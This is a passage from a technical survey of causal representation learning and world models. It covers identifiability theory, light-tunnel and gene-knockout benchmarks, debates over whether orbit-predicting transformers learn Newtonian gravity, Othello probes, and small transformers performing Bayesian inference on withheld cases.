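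A network that learned a and b would lose no information about the lamp, and a probe trained on labelled photographs could still recover the brightness from these two variables. But they would represent interventions badly. Turning up the lamp changes both a and b. Raising a while holding b fixed produces a picture of a brighter, higher lamp, which doesn't correspond to any single change in the world.

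Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new factors that have the same joint distribution but each depend on all the old ones. If two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, one can convert each to a normal scale, rotate the pair and convert back. With the rotation above, factors of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.82 and 0.82.

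The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible mixing function. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have a structure that favours the true factors, and that a method with a suitable inductive bias could exploit it. They tested whether existing methods had such a bias by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. The study covered six methods that encourage these numbers to be independent, seven datasets with known true factors, and 50 random seeds for each setting.

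The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without using the true factors. They also found no evidence that models with better-separated factors needed fewer examples to learn later tasks.

### What can make the factors identifiable

An intervention can distinguish the true factors from a rotated version. Suppose that someone takes a second set of photographs and varies the lamp's brightness more widely, so that its variance is 4 instead of 1. In the true description, only one factor has changed and the two are still independent. In the rotated description, both numbers have a variance of 2.5 and their correlation is −0.6. A learner given the information that only one factor changed can therefore reject the rotated description.

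Restricting the mixing function can make interventions unnecessary. If each measurement is a weighted sum of independent hidden signals, as when several microphones record several speakers, independent component analysis can separate the signals from the measurements alone. This works because a mixture of independent signals is closer to a normal distribution than the signals themselves are. If the signals are already normal, this difference disappears and the rotation problem returns. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, the method is not guaranteed to recover the signals, whatever their distribution.

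Paired views are different measurements of the same event, and they depend on some of the same factors. A video and a sound recording of a street may both depend on the traffic, while only the video depends on the colour of the cars. A method can look for information the two views share and discard the rest. In general, this recovers the shared factors as a group without separating them.

The order of events also helps, because an earlier state can influence a later one but not the reverse. Some time-series methods use both this order and a record of which factor someone changed at each step.

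Developers can also supply the true factors during training. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulator's states. Its theorem guarantees the correct causal graph only if training ties the learned factors to those states. On a simulated physics benchmark, adding the plug-in raised one model's score from 11 to 41 for picking the correct outcome of an intervention. This is evidence that separated factors can help with interventions, but it doesn't show that a model can find those factors without being given them.

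### Recovering factors by comparing interventions

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow a complicated mixing function but make strong assumptions about the hidden factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. The method has four steps:

1. Collect one set of images without interventions and another set for each hidden factor, in which somebody intervened on that factor alone.
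2. Train a network to compute as many numbers from each image as there are hidden factors, and to use them to tell each intervention set from the ordinary images.
3. Restrict the way the network combines these numbers to the formulas that linear relations and normal noise allow.
4. Take the numbers as estimates of the hidden factors, and work out the causal graph from the fitted formulas.

The comparison in the second step removes the unknown mixing function. If p₀ is the distribution without interventions and pᵢ the distribution after an intervention on factor i, then

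pᵢ(x) = pᵢ(z) · |det J(x)| and p₀(x) = p₀(z) · |det J(x)|.

The term |det J(x)| accounts for the way the mixing function stretches or squeezes the space of factors. The interventions don't alter the mixing function, so this term cancels:

log [pᵢ(x) / p₀(x)] = log [pᵢ(z) / p₀(z)].

When both conditions have the same number of images, the left side is the log-odds an ideal classifier would assign to the intervention. The right side depends only on the factors.

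Take two factors, where z₁ has mean 0 and variance 1 and z₂ equals z₁ plus noise of variance 1. One intervention raises the mean of z₁ to 2. The other cuts z₂ off from z₁ and gives it a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The ideal log-odds are

for the intervention on z₁: L₁ = 2z₁ − 2

for the intervention on z₂: L₂ = z₁²/2 − z₁z₂ + 2z₂ − 2.

L₁ gives z₁ directly, and L₂ then gives z₂ for every image except those where z₁ is exactly 2. The terms z₁²/2 and −z₁z₂ appear only because z₁ influences z₂ in the ordinary images, so they also reveal the causal arrow from z₁ to z₂. The network isn't given the coefficients beforehand, but under the assumptions the log-odds contain nothing more complicated than squares and products of the factors.

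If the assumptions hold and the data are unlimited, Buchholz and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the method can recover the causal graph, as well as the factors up to their order and scale. The network learns to classify images much as it does under ERM. It can find the hidden factors because of how the images were collected, just as the shopkeeper's coin toss let ordinary training find the effect of shorts.

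These conditions are hard to meet because someone must intervene on each hidden factor separately before anyone knows how to measure it. The software also assumes that the same factors always produce exactly the same image, with no camera noise.

### Testing the methods in a light tunnel

Researchers mostly test causal representation learning methods on synthetic data generated to match the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, because it is a real system whose hidden causes they could set.

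An earlier experiment with the tunnel shows why recovering those causes would be useful. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann used linear models to predict a light sensor's reading. A model that used only the light source's settings, which cause the reading, was the most stable when the researchers intervened on parts of the tunnel. Models with additional variables were more accurate on the training distribution but did worse when an intervention affected those variables. All of these models received the settings as numbers, but a model that receives only images would first have to infer them from the images.

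At one end of the tunnel is a lamp with red, green and blue LEDs, and at the other is a camera. Between them are two polarising filters, which a computer can rotate, and several light sensors. The hidden causes are the three LED settings and the two filter angles, θ₁ and θ₂. The amount of light that reaches the camera is proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small number for the light that leaks through even when the filters are at right angles. Parallel filters let through the most light, and filters at 45 degrees to each other let through about half as much.

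This formula depends only on the difference between the angles, but light reflecting off the filters' frames also forms a halo at the edge of the image, which shows the position of each filter. Without some such trace, no method could recover the two angles separately, and failing to do so would be little evidence against a method. Gamella and colleagues also trained a network on images labelled with the true settings, and it reliably recovered all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

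The researchers drew the five settings from their own causal model, which met the assumptions of the methods they tested. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about how causes produce measurements, but not whether causes in nature follow linear relations or any other assumed pattern.

A simulator built for comparison calculates images and sensor readings from the same five settings. Its images come from a small neural network and closely resemble the real ones. Unlike the tunnel, it always gives the same output for the same settings, without LED flicker or sensor noise.

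They tested one method from each of three families. The method of Buchholz and colleagues received 10,000 images without interventions and another 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five settings. CITRIS, a method for time series, received sequences of images with a record of which setting had changed at each step. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method and score | Perfect score | Real tunnel | Simulator |
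|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues: average correlation between learned and true settings | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Buchholz and colleagues: number of wrong, missing or reversed arrows | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: match between each learned factor and its own setting (R²) | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong setting (R²) | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

Buchholz and colleagues' method did fairly well on the simulator, so the images' nonlinearity alone was not too hard for it. On real images it recovered little, and its five runs produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, perhaps because noise makes it harder to detect what each intervention changed. This is plausible, but the simulator may also leave out details of the tunnel other than noise.

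CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The researchers left out the part of its original procedure that used the true factors to choose between models during training, because nobody would have those factors in a real application. They suspect that one of the method's components failed and disrupted the others, but they could not find the cause.

The third method, which uses paired views, had mixed results. Gamella and colleagues divided the tunnel's measurements into four views: the camera images, the lamp's electric current together with two pairs of light sensors, and one angle sensor for each filter. The method consistently recovered the colour settings from the images and the light sensors, but it failed to recover the angle from the images and an angle sensor, although the sensor's reading was almost identical to the true angle. The sensor network had learned the angle, but the image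 network had not. Results on the simulator were similar.

In theory, the method requires that different settings always produce different measurements in each view. Yet it succeeded with the light sensors, which violate this condition, and not with the angle sensors, which meet it. After seeing the results, Gamella and colleagues guessed that colours are easier to recover because a digital image stores red, green and blue separately.

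The researchers stress that the tunnel is simpler than most systems scientists study, so a method that fails there will probably fail on harder ones, but success would not guarantee that it works elsewhere.

Two of the three methods did no better on the simulator, so real-world noise can't be the main reason they failed. Identifiability doesn't guarantee that training will find the factors, and the methods' theorems also assume unlimited data. Gamella and colleagues tried many training settings, reproduced synthetic experiments from the original papers and consulted their authors, but they could not rule out that different networks or more data would have helped. They also found that small implementation choices could change the results drastically. The test is therefore strong evidence against using these methods in their current form, but it doesn't refute their theorems.

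### Predicting the effects of unseen gene knockouts

Cell biology is one of the main intended uses of causal representation learning, because biologists can carry out many interventions. They can use the gene-editing technique CRISPR to switch off a single gene, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. The hidden factors are cellular programs, such as the activity of a pathway that influences many genes.

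Nobody can set or directly measure all these programs, so researchers can't check a model's hidden factors against the truth the way they could in the light tunnel. Instead, they usually exclude one knockout from the training data and test whether the model predicts its effects.

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces CITE-VAE for this task. It is a variational autoencoder whose hidden factors are divided into programs that respond to knockouts and background programs that don't. It is trained to reconstruct gene activity and to predict how the programs change over time. The training objective also penalises differences in the background programs between treated and untreated cells, as well as the number of influences among the responsive programs. Measuring a cell destroys it, so the method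 has to match groups of different cells from one time to the next.

The method comes with a theorem similar to that of Buchholz and colleagues. If its assumptions hold, the responsive programs are identifiable up to their order, scale and a constant shift, while the background programs are identifiable only as a group. One assumption is that each responsive program has at least two sufficiently different knockouts, in addition to a reference condition. Another is that, for each responsive program, some condition removes the influence of its causes. With 22 knockouts for training and untreated cells as the reference, the first assumption can hold for at most 11 responsive programs.

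Jiang and colleagues first tested recovery on synthetic image sequences, which they generated from 11 known factors, such as an object's position and colour, to fit the theorem's assumptions. They predicted the true factors from the learned ones with an R² of 0.959 for the responsive group and 0.998 for the background group. To make these predictions, they trained a flexible nonlinear model on the true factors, and this model could have undone a mixture such as the rotated lamp factors. The high scores therefore show that the learned factors contain the right information, but they are weaker evidence that each one corresponds to a single true factor.

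The real data came from human stem cells with 23 single-gene knockouts. Jiang and colleagues trained each model on 22 knockouts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each gene. They compared CITE-VAE with several other models. ElasticNet is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. SAMS-VAE and Discrepancy-VAE also model hidden causes, while scGPT and UCE are large networks that other researchers had already trained on big collections of cells.

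| Model | Average error, all genes | Correlation with actual changes | AUC, affected genes | Average precision, affected genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticNet | 0.011 | – | 0.925 | 0.625 |
| CITE-VAE | 0.033 | 0.691 | 0.931 | 0.617 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.082 | 0.621 | 0.941 | 0.534 |
| Discrepancy-VAE | 0.111 | 0.232 | 0.622 | 0.322 |
| scGPT | 0.010 | 0.516 | 0.919 | 0.092 |
| UCE | 0.041 | 0.514 | 0.933 | 0.101 |

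Another common score, R² across all genes, was above 0.95 for every model in the table. It is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the knockout's effects, because when most genes hardly change, a model can score well by predicting each gene's typical activity. The last three columns focus on the genes that respond most.

The results only partly support Jiang and colleagues' claim that CITE-VAE is substantially better than ElasticNet on these genes. The two models perform about equally on AUC and average precision, with differences far smaller than the reported variation, and ElasticNet has a lower average error across all genes. CITE-VAE's clear advantage is in the correlation between predicted and actual changes, where it scores highest of any model. ElasticNet has no correlation score because the researchers judged the measure degenerate or uninformative for it, which can happen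 when a model's predicted changes don't vary.

Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret because the precision scores don't all seem to use the same set of genes. RENGE, a time-series method in the same study, had an average precision of 0.970 but an AUC of 0.594, which is close to chance. A ranking that poor can reach that precision only if nearly all the tested genes count as affected, whereas scGPT's average precision of 0.092 is possible only if few do.

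Modelling hidden causes did not ensure good predictions. Discrepancy-VAE, whose paper also proves an identifiability result, did worse than ElasticNet on every measure where both have a score. Part of the reason may be that the theorems concern the knockouts in the training data. Even if a model recovered every cellular program correctly, predicting the effect of a new knockout would still require knowing which programs the knockout affects, and by how much. Experiments on other genes can't determine this without a further assumption, such as that genes with similar functions have similar effects.

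## Whether a model that predicts orbits learns gravity

Planetary motion is an easier test case than cell biology, because physicists know the law behind it and a simulator can supply any number of examples. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with the force of gravity. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained only to predict positions also learns about that force.

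The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that moved under the star's gravity but didn't affect one another. They recorded each system as a sequence of positions, taken every week or every six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bins. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the true positions. When predicting one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

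### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues' "inductive bias probe", unlike ordinary probes, retrains copies of the network on small new tasks to test how they generalise from a few examples. If a network has learned the true state of a system, it should tend to learn new rules that depend on that state.

One of their simpler examples is a counter that moves left or right, or stays still, on a row of five squares. Many different sequences of moves end on the same square. The test has five steps:

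1. Choose the state that the network should have learned, in this case the counter's current square.
2. Invent a task by giving each square a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending on the same square have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat this for 100 tasks and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

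Two metrics summarise the comparison:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between inputs with different states. Both are averages over tasks and pairs, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always predicts 0 would have a perfect R-IB but a very poor D-IB. On the row of five squares, a transformer's most likely next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB.

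The state of a planet and its star consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. For the orbit model, Vafa and colleagues therefore used tasks whose answers were linear functions of these numbers. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The transformer should have given similar answers for any two orbits where the oracle did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

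### Asking for the force

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the time steps. Its predictions for the other steps were poor. An oracle that predicted each force by averaging the known forces for the two most similar true states did well.

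Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the size of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. They included F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as though it builds a different law for each sample.

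The formulas are weak evidence for this. No planet in the simulation has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) varies by only a few parts in a million, so the formula is practically a constant. The search probably found no useful relation between the predictions and the masses or distance. That would be a failure to predict force, but it would not be evidence of a separate law.

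The way the researchers scored the predictions may have contributed. Fine-tuning minimised the squared error, and the force varies by a factor of roughly two billion across the simulated systems. This loss gives large forces nearly all the weight, so a network can make huge relative errors on small forces while barely increasing the loss.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in a two-body system and the size of the force at ten of 450 time steps, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models predicted the force poorly at most of the remaining steps. The task was solvable, because force multiplied by squared distance stays constant within each system. In the paper's sample prompt, this product is about 0.0212 at both of the labelled steps shown. These models are now several generations old, and the test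 covered only five systems.

### Can orbits reveal a planet's mass?

The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path hardly does. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration:

a = F/m₁ = G m₂ / r².

The planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its motion, so a planet a hundred times as heavy as the Earth could follow the Earth's orbit at the same speed, although the force on it would be a hundred times as large. The star's mass, however, determines how quickly a planet completes an orbit of a given size.

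In principle, a planet's mass can also be inferred from how much its pull moves its star. Vafa and colleagues describe this movement as negligible in their data, and rounding would usually have hidden it. Jupiter, for example, moves the Sun by about 0.005 AU, roughly a third of the width of one bin. Only heavy planets on wide orbits could have moved the star by several bins.

A light planet's mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulation, therefore can't be determined from the positions. Even a predictor that extracted all the information in the positions would have to use an average for m₁, so its predictions would follow F ∝ m₂/r² instead of the full law. The oracle could recover the full law because its input included the masses, so its success doesn't show that the transformer's input was sufficient.

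Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including the force at two time steps from each test system in the fine-tuning data. One force value is enough to calculate the product of the masses, since G m₁m₂ = F r². But the transformer would have had to store this product in its weights for each of 1,000 systems and recognise each system from its positions.

Two other results are harder to attribute to unknown masses. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each sequence had magnitude 1. Both masses then cancel, so the positions alone determine the answer. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. If the data show both bodies, the ratio of their distances from the centre of mass gives the ratio of their masses, and the orbital period gives the total mass. This transformer also failed, and symbolic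 regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). The masses may still have been hard to estimate, because the bodies were light and moved slowly. Two bodies 20 AU apart with a combined mass one hundredth of the Sun's take about 900 years to complete an orbit.

Even when mass plays no part, a recording may not be enough to identify the law of force. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. If the two are equally strong at distance 1, a body can move in the same circle under either, so even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit can't show which force is acting.

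Releasing the body from rest at distance 2 would distinguish gravity from the spring-like pull. Its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like pull. With the measurement noise in Yuan and Liu's example, one reading shortly after release would pick the wrong law about 25% of the time, and the average of nine readings about 2% of the time. The transformer's training data didn't have the circle's ambiguity, because most of its orbits were ellipses, and gravity puts the star at a focus of the ellipse while a spring-like pull would put it at the centre.

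*LLM-IDEA* (2026) builds a similar ambiguity into a test for AI agents that try to discover physical laws. Two bodies have hidden charges that affect their motion only through their product, so charges of 2 and 3 produce the same trajectories as charges of 1 and 6. A second way of observing the system makes it possible to identify each charge, so the test can show whether an agent notices when its data are insufficient.

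### Othello boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces, to investigate what networks rely on if not the true state. They trained five types of network on 20 million games, recorded as lists of moves, to predict the next move. Each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time, but all five had mediocre scores on the inductive bias probe. The transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB.

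Two different boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

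This suggests that the networks group boards by the information needed to predict the next move. The ignored differences can still affect later moves, but a transformer processes the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction, so it can recompute the relevant parts of the board. The evidence isn't conclusive, because boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which could account for some of the gap.

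A network can score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. The table compares the pretrained transformer with one that started from random weights. The last column shows their accuracy after fine-tuning to predict which player has more pieces.

| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
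| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

The pretrained network adapted much better despite its lower scores. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that networks with better scores also do better on new tasks that depend on the board. They support this with correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but report only the size of each correlation, not its sign. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations are nearly the same size but negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks), so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. One untrained network with an extreme ratio strongly influences these figures, so they don't show that a high score is harmful, but they do undermine the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will adapt.

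### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how its developers set it up. It received the 7,000 bins as unrelated symbols and had to learn from data which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe on the released model to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the bin in the network, and got an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network with coordinates this distorted can't calculate distances reliably, let alone forces. The distortion may matter less than they suggest, since the transformer predicted positions very accurately and could have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read.

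In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers. This made its errors accumulate when it extended an orbit from its own predictions, sometimes until the predicted planet fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network much more stable. With the best settings for each, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than binned ones at every training set size.

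The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could use. Under Newton's laws, two are enough if the star's mass is known and the time step Δt is short:

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. A network that is given many positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the quantities each method uses, and reported the best result from any layer.

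| Positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The transition between them was gradual as the number of positions increased, and an R² of 0.9 means that each network also contained much information about the other description.

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise, because it uses many positions at once. Rounding would have had an effect similar to noise in the original study. The Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by about 0.014 AU in one week (the last term of the formula above), which is the width of one bin. For Jupiter the bend is about 27 times smaller, so three consecutive weekly positions contain almost no information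 about the force. A predictor needs a much longer record, and ERM does not favor describing that record in terms of force.

### What the two-position network shows

High probe accuracy for force is less surprising in the two-position network than it may seem. Rearranging the formula gives

a(t) ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt².

The acceleration is therefore nearly a weighted sum of the network's prediction and its two inputs. For a circular orbit at distance 1, with the time step in these experiments, this sum is within 0.3% of the true acceleration. If the activations still contain both inputs when the network produces its output, a linear probe can read the force from those activations even if the network never calculated it as a separate step.

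Editing the activations would test whether the network uses the force. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) does this for a transformer trained on taxi routes by replacing the internal feature for one street intersection with the feature for another. On 200 routes, the network then chose the correct move from the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% for random intersection features. Edits along directions found by probes succeeded at most 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues' evidence for the two kinds of orbit network comes from probes alone, and they list this as a limitation.

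The reply also used a simpler simulation than the original study. It set the star's mass, multiplied by the gravitational constant, to 1 in every system, so force depended only on the planet's position. The original study used stars from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass. With varying masses, two positions aren't enough to predict the next one, because the planet's path would bend more sharply around a heavier star. The network would need at least a third position to estimate the star's mass. The reply therefore shows that a transformer can make force easy to read when the star's mass doesn't vary, but it doesn't repeat the harder test that the original model failed.

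Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force, unlike one that fits curves, can handle situations far outside its training data. They didn't test this, and the advantage would probably depend on what changed. If a passing object pushed the planet onto a new orbit, the two-position network would need only two positions from that orbit, while the 100-position network might keep fitting an ellipse to positions from the old one. But if the star were twice as heavy, the two-position network couldn't detect the difference and would bend the path too little. The 100-position network could at least detect signs of the extra mass in the planet's earlier motion.

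Liu takes a more moderate position in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper. He compares the Keplerian network to a person who can catch a ball without knowing any equations, and argues that several models of the world can be equally good when the only task is to predict how planets move. He expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's description, because fitting ellipses fails for chaotic systems while the laws of force still apply. His expectation resembles Richens and Everitt's argument that adapting to many shifts requires causal knowledge, but no experiment on these transformers has tested it.

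### Reading the force without retraining

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge that Vafa and colleagues were trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of obtaining the force from it. The table shows averages over 50 test sets with conditions outside the pretraining range.

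| Method | Average percentage error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the positions themselves | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Retraining the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

After full retraining, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the activations, but the star's mass was as easy to read as before. The fine-tuning data followed the original study and gave every star a mass of 1, whereas the pretraining data covered a wide range of masses. Internò and colleagues suggest that the network adapted to this narrow set and lost features needed outside it.

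Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a network had already learned. In simulations of exploding stars, where the networks predicted the next state poorly, a linear probe estimated the total energy with 140% error, and full retraining reduced the error to 18%. The retrained network had learned the new task from its labels, so the low error is little evidence of what it had learned before.

The correlation of 0.91 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose which layer to probe by its results on the same 50 test sets. They also describe training their probes on data from the pretraining distribution, so the probe may have had more varied examples than the retrained network. The formula they extracted from the probe is only approximate. It contains a 1/r² term, but adds a separate expression for the star's mass instead of multiplying by it. The formula omits the planet's mass,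 which is expected if the positions don't reveal it.

The two studies measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the activations contain much of the information about force, so the original failure doesn't prove that the transformer had learned nothing related to gravity. Vafa and colleagues show that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't make good use of that information, which still matters in practice because developers often adapt networks by fine-tuning them.

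### Plausible paths in the wrong proportions

A network can also produce realistic motion while getting a hidden quantity wrong across many examples. Nishi, Tang and colleagues studied this in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026), mainly using diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. They trained one on paths through a maze, with all lengths within a set range equally common. The model learned to navigate the maze, but its paths were longer on average than the training paths.

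Small errors can lengthen a path even if they are equally likely in every direction. If a path should run straight but each point is slightly too far to the left or right, the resulting zigzag is longer than the straight line. When the sideways errors are independent and typically a tenth of a step, the path is about 1% longer. A loss based on positions penalizes these errors only slightly, and the training objective doesn't include length.

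The researchers also used sequences that a single hidden number r determines, through the rule

xₜ₊₁ = r · min(xₜ, 1 − xₜ).

In the training data, r was spread evenly between 0 and 2. The model was trained only on the sequences, not on r, and the researchers estimated r for each sequence it generated. Estimates between about 1.1 and 1.4 were too common, and estimates above about 1.5 were too rare. Most sequences could look reasonable even though the mixture was wrong. In the stork example's terms, this is an error in P(u), the frequency of each value of the hidden cause.

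Nishi and colleagues attribute the shift to small errors that make one value look like another more often than the reverse. Suppose two values are equally common, and errors make 10% of sequences with the first appear to have the second, but only 2% the other way. The second value's share then rises from 50% to 54%. To predict such shifts, the researchers altered training sequences by swapping short pieces for similar ones from other sequences and adding noise, then measured the hidden quantity again. The results closely matched the trained models' errors in the maze, in three artificial tasks and in a simulation of a double pendulum. The researchers had set the overall size of the alterations to match each model's error, but the method predicted the direction of the shift without being fitted to it.

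Showing the model more examples of the rare values didn't reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Giving the model the desired value as an input worked well in the artificial tasks but only partly in the maze and the pendulum. The most consistent remedy was to change the coordinates in which the model represented its data, so that likely errors moved sequences between values about equally often in both directions. This requires developers to know before training which quantity matters. Transformers trained on the artificial rule also produced the wrong mixture, but the method for predicting the shift so far covers only diffusion models.

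## Small models tested on causes withheld from training

The orbit experiments were hard to interpret partly because a planet's recorded positions don't always determine the force on it. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used a much smaller problem in which every correct prediction is a simple probability. They left one kind of inference out of training and tested whether transformers could still make it.

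### One cause and two effects

In the data, a cause takes one of two values with equal probability. It has two effects, and each matches the cause's value with a fixed probability. Each example is a triplet that lists the cause and both effects in random order. Suppose the cause is written as A or a, and its effects as B or b and C or c, with capitals for one value and small letters for the other. The network might receive triplets such as BAC, cab and Cba. It isn't told how these six symbols are related, so it has to learn from the data that A and a are values of one variable and that B is evidence for A.

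Mohammadpour and Franke used three sets of symbols, which they call contexts. All three had the same structure, but the effects matched the cause with probability 0.7 in one context, 0.8 in another and 0.9 in the third. The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, to predict the next symbol. For each transformer, they chose one context in which they never trained it to predict the cause after both effects. If they chose the context with the symbols above, for example, they would not train it to predict the final A in BCA. They still trained it on triplets from that context in which the cause came first or second.

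The correct inference follows from Bayes' rule. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, seeing B makes A four times as likely as a. The effects are independent once the cause is fixed, so the odds multiply:

odds of A after B and C = (0.8/0.2) · (0.8/0.2) = 16

P(A | B, C) = 16/17 ≈ 0.94.

If the effects disagree, the odds are 4 · ¼ = 1, and the two values are equally likely.

| Chance that an effect matches | Correct confidence after one effect | After two that agree | After two that disagree |
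|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

On a logarithmic scale, each effect adds or subtracts the same amount, λ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a match. Two agreeing effects therefore give 2λ.

### How close the networks came

In the withheld cases, the networks were particularly good at predicting that the missing symbol would be the cause, but less accurate in the probabilities they gave its two values. The average KL divergence between their predictions and the exact Bayesian ones was about ten times as large as the average over all positions, though far smaller than for random predictions.

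The networks' log-odds matched λ after one effect but consistently fell short of 2λ after two agreeing effects, so their probabilities were too close to 0.5. For example, a network that reached only 1.5λ in the 0.8 context would give odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.94.

This is a narrow distribution shift. The causal graph is the same in every context, and all the symbols appear many times in training. The network has already learned what B alone and C alone imply about the cause in the withheld context, and it has learned from the other two contexts how a second effect changes the answer, so it only has to combine these. The cause is also hidden in a weaker sense than elsewhere in this subject, because its symbol appears in the data and is missing only until the network reaches it.

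How the researchers chose which version of each network to keep may also have helped. They kept the version whose predictions on validation data were closest to the Bayesian probabilities on average across the contexts. If those data included the withheld cases, the researchers chose versions using answers that were not used in training.

### How the networks count evidence

Mohammadpour and Franke found that each symbol's embedding was close to the sum of a part for its variable (cause, first effect or second effect) and a smaller part for its value. The value part pointed in much the same direction for all three variables, so A, B and C had similar value parts although nothing in the symbols marked them as alike. The two values of an effect were further apart in contexts where effects were more reliable.

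The network's attention step then roughly averaged the embeddings of the two symbols it had received. The parts for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third:

(v_B + v_C)/2 = −v_A/2.

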